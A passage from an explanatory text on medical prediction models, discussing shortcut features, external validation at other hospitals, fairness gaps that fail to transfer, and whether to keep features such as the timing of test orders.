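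Confining a network to the abnormal region does not always improve its accuracy on data unlike the training data. Parmar et al. (2022), in *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, found that methods that do this, including the attribution penalties of Ross and Viviano, did no better than ordinary training. Parts of the background carried useful information. Wider masks that covered every relevant region significantly improved results on such data, but the methods also needed more training images to beat ordinary training. Masks that were too narrow may therefore explain some of the disappointing results for region penalties.

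### External tests from 2025 and 2026

*Beyond Classification* (2026) still lists scanner artefacts, image borders and background textures among the shortcuts that medical classifiers may exploit. Yet recent studies of constraints rarely compare constrained and unconstrained models at both the training hospital and other hospitals.

In the 2026 bladder cancer study, monotone constraints made no difference to the AUC at hospitals left out of training. But all the hospitals belonged to one trial. If the reversed effect of tumour stage came from how doctors in the trial treated advanced tumours, it would appear at every hospital, and the test could not show any benefit from removing it. A fairer test would use patients from ordinary clinics.

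The intensive-care warning system that clinicians reviewed rule by rule kept most of its gain in F1 score on the Boston patients. The blood transfusion study also tested its constrained model at another hospital, but the reported figures are inconsistent, so the apparent gain is hard to trust.

### Fairness that does not carry over

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence that the benefits of removing a shortcut can fail to carry over to other hospitals. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, some in the ordinary way and others with methods meant to remove demographic shortcuts or improve generalisation. For most findings, they defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients the network missed.

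With ordinary training, the gap for an enlarged heart was about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some of the corrected networks closed this gap and had a similar AUC, so by that measure, removing the shortcut barely reduced performance at the training hospital. But for some findings, the fairer networks had lower average precision and F1 scores. In recognising X-rays with no abnormality, the accuracy of their predicted probabilities also differed more between groups.

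The networks with the best AUC on X-rays from their training collection also tended to have the best AUC on X-rays from five other collections. Fairness was less predictable. In five of 16 combinations of finding and demographic attribute, networks with smaller fairness gaps on the training collection tended to have larger gaps on the others, and in three more the two gaps were only weakly related.

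For example, a network trained in California misclassified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, this error became 3.9 percentage points more common for women but only 0.8 points more common for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A correction fitted to the Californian patients could not have accounted for that difference.

These results concern fairness gaps more than accuracy, and removing demographic information may still help at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues also measured how well a simple model could recover age, sex or race from each network's internal numbers. Choosing the networks from which these were hardest to recover gave smaller fairness gaps elsewhere than choosing the networks with the smallest gaps where they were trained. Of the training methods, the one that explicitly removes demographic information gave the fairest results elsewhere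 on average. A developer would therefore do better to measure the demographic information in a network than to rely on a small gap where it was trained. However, Yang and colleagues considered only networks whose AUC was within 5% of the best ordinary network's, so the study does not show how much a more drastic removal would reduce accuracy.

Some demographic information also belongs in a diagnosis. Sex, for example, causally affects breast cancer risk, so a model that ignored it would be less accurate at every hospital. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model should rely on such attributes only as much as their true effects justify.

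### When critical features shift

The scanner example assumes that clinical signs are equally reliable everywhere. Suppose instead that at a new hospital the signs give the right diagnosis in only 65% of patients, while the mark matches the right diagnosis in 70%. The constrained model would be less accurate than the unconstrained one at both the original hospital and the new one, even though it uses the features that clinicians chose.

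Differences in equipment can cause such a shift. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses* describes an MRI model for kidney masses that did worse on other manufacturers' scanners than on GE's. Patients can differ too. *The Case for Local AI Development* discusses software that detects tuberculosis and silicosis in former miners in southern Africa, and warns that performance falls when a disease presents differently from the training cases. Silicosis can look like tuberculosis on an X-ray, so a shadow that is nearly decisive evidence of tuberculosis in one population may be much weaker evidence among miners.

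Treatment can also make a sign less informative. If one hospital gives patients paracetamol before taking their temperature, fever will be a poorer guide to infection there than at a hospital that takes it first.

The same diagnosis can mean different things at different hospitals. At Mount Sinai, the software that labelled the X-rays counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist explicitly mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. *Strategies for Creating Robust Patient Groups to Study Diverse Conditions* notes that the criteria for schizophrenia vary more than those for cancer, where tissue samples provide an accepted standard, and that doctors differ in how specific their billing codes are. A model can therefore lose accuracy at another hospital without using any shortcut. Before blaming the model, the developer should check how each hospital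 measures the critical features and assigns the diagnosis.

### Features that record what doctors did

Hospital records describe what staff do as well as how patients are. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) studied 272 common laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was significantly associated with survival. The time of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did in 118 of the 174 tests for which it compared the two.

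Doctors test sick patients more often, and they order tests at unusual hours when they are worried. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients whom anaesthetists had rated class 4 on a standard severity scale had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those rated class 1, the healthiest.

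The argument for keeping such features is that they contain real information. A doctor who finds a patient grey and confused may order a blood test at three in the morning, and if the record has no field for how ill the patient looks, the time of the order may be the only trace of that judgement. Deleting everything outside the experts' list can substantially reduce accuracy, as it did for the *C. difficile* model. Agniel and colleagues also argue that researchers can learn about patients' health from care processes if they model those processes explicitly.

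The argument against relying on test orders is that their meaning depends on hospital routine. Suppose that 5% of patients at the hospital where the model was trained have a blood test at night, and that 20% of them die, compared with 2% of the other patients. Another hospital with similar patients tests everyone at night. A model that uses only the time of the test would predict a 20% risk for every patient there, although the average is 2.9%, and it could no longer distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

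Such a model may also give doctors little new information, because an alarm triggered by an urgent test order comes after the doctor has become concerned. The model's predictions can change the feature it depends on. If doctors order fewer tests for patients rated low-risk, the missing orders lower the predicted risk further, even if those patients are getting worse.

Whether a model should use the timing of orders depends partly on its purpose, as with the asthma pattern. The timing can help a hospital forecast how many beds it will need next week, as long as its routines stay the same, but it is much less suitable for a warning system meant to detect deterioration before the staff do.

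### Using an external test to decide

The developer can train one model with the disputed feature and one without it, then compare them on the same patients, both at home and at several other hospitals. If removing the feature lowers accuracy at home, the results elsewhere help to explain why:

| Effect of removal elsewhere | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls by about as much as at home | The feature carries information that the hospitals share |
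| Accuracy hardly changes | The feature was useful only at home |
| Accuracy rises | The feature misleads the model elsewhere |

In the first case there is a good argument for keeping the feature, and in the third for removing it. In the second, the developer can keep it for the home hospital and leave it out of the version for other hospitals. An additive model makes this easy, because those hospitals can flatten the curve for the time of an order.

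The choice of hospitals matters more than their number. Testing the classifier at five hospitals that all draw blood in a morning round cannot show how its accuracy changes when the routine does, but testing it at one that draws blood at different hours might. Each hospital also needs enough patients with the disease for a precise estimate. With 39 cases of pneumonia in Indiana, the 95% interval for the main network's AUC was 0.745 to 0.885, and halving its width would take roughly four times as many cases.

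A much smaller sample can be enough to check a suspected shortcut directly. In the scanner example, the developer only has to count how often the mark agrees with the diagnosis at the new hospital. A hundred patients would usually be enough to distinguish 50% agreement from 80%, the level at which the two models are equally accurate.

An external test cannot reveal that a model relies on features such as chest drains, because these predict the diagnosis at every hospital. The developer should therefore make the comparison using only information that was available before doctors acted. Old records also cannot show how doctors would change their orders in response to the model. To find that out, a hospital has to run a trial or monitor the model's predictions and the doctors' orders once the model is in use.
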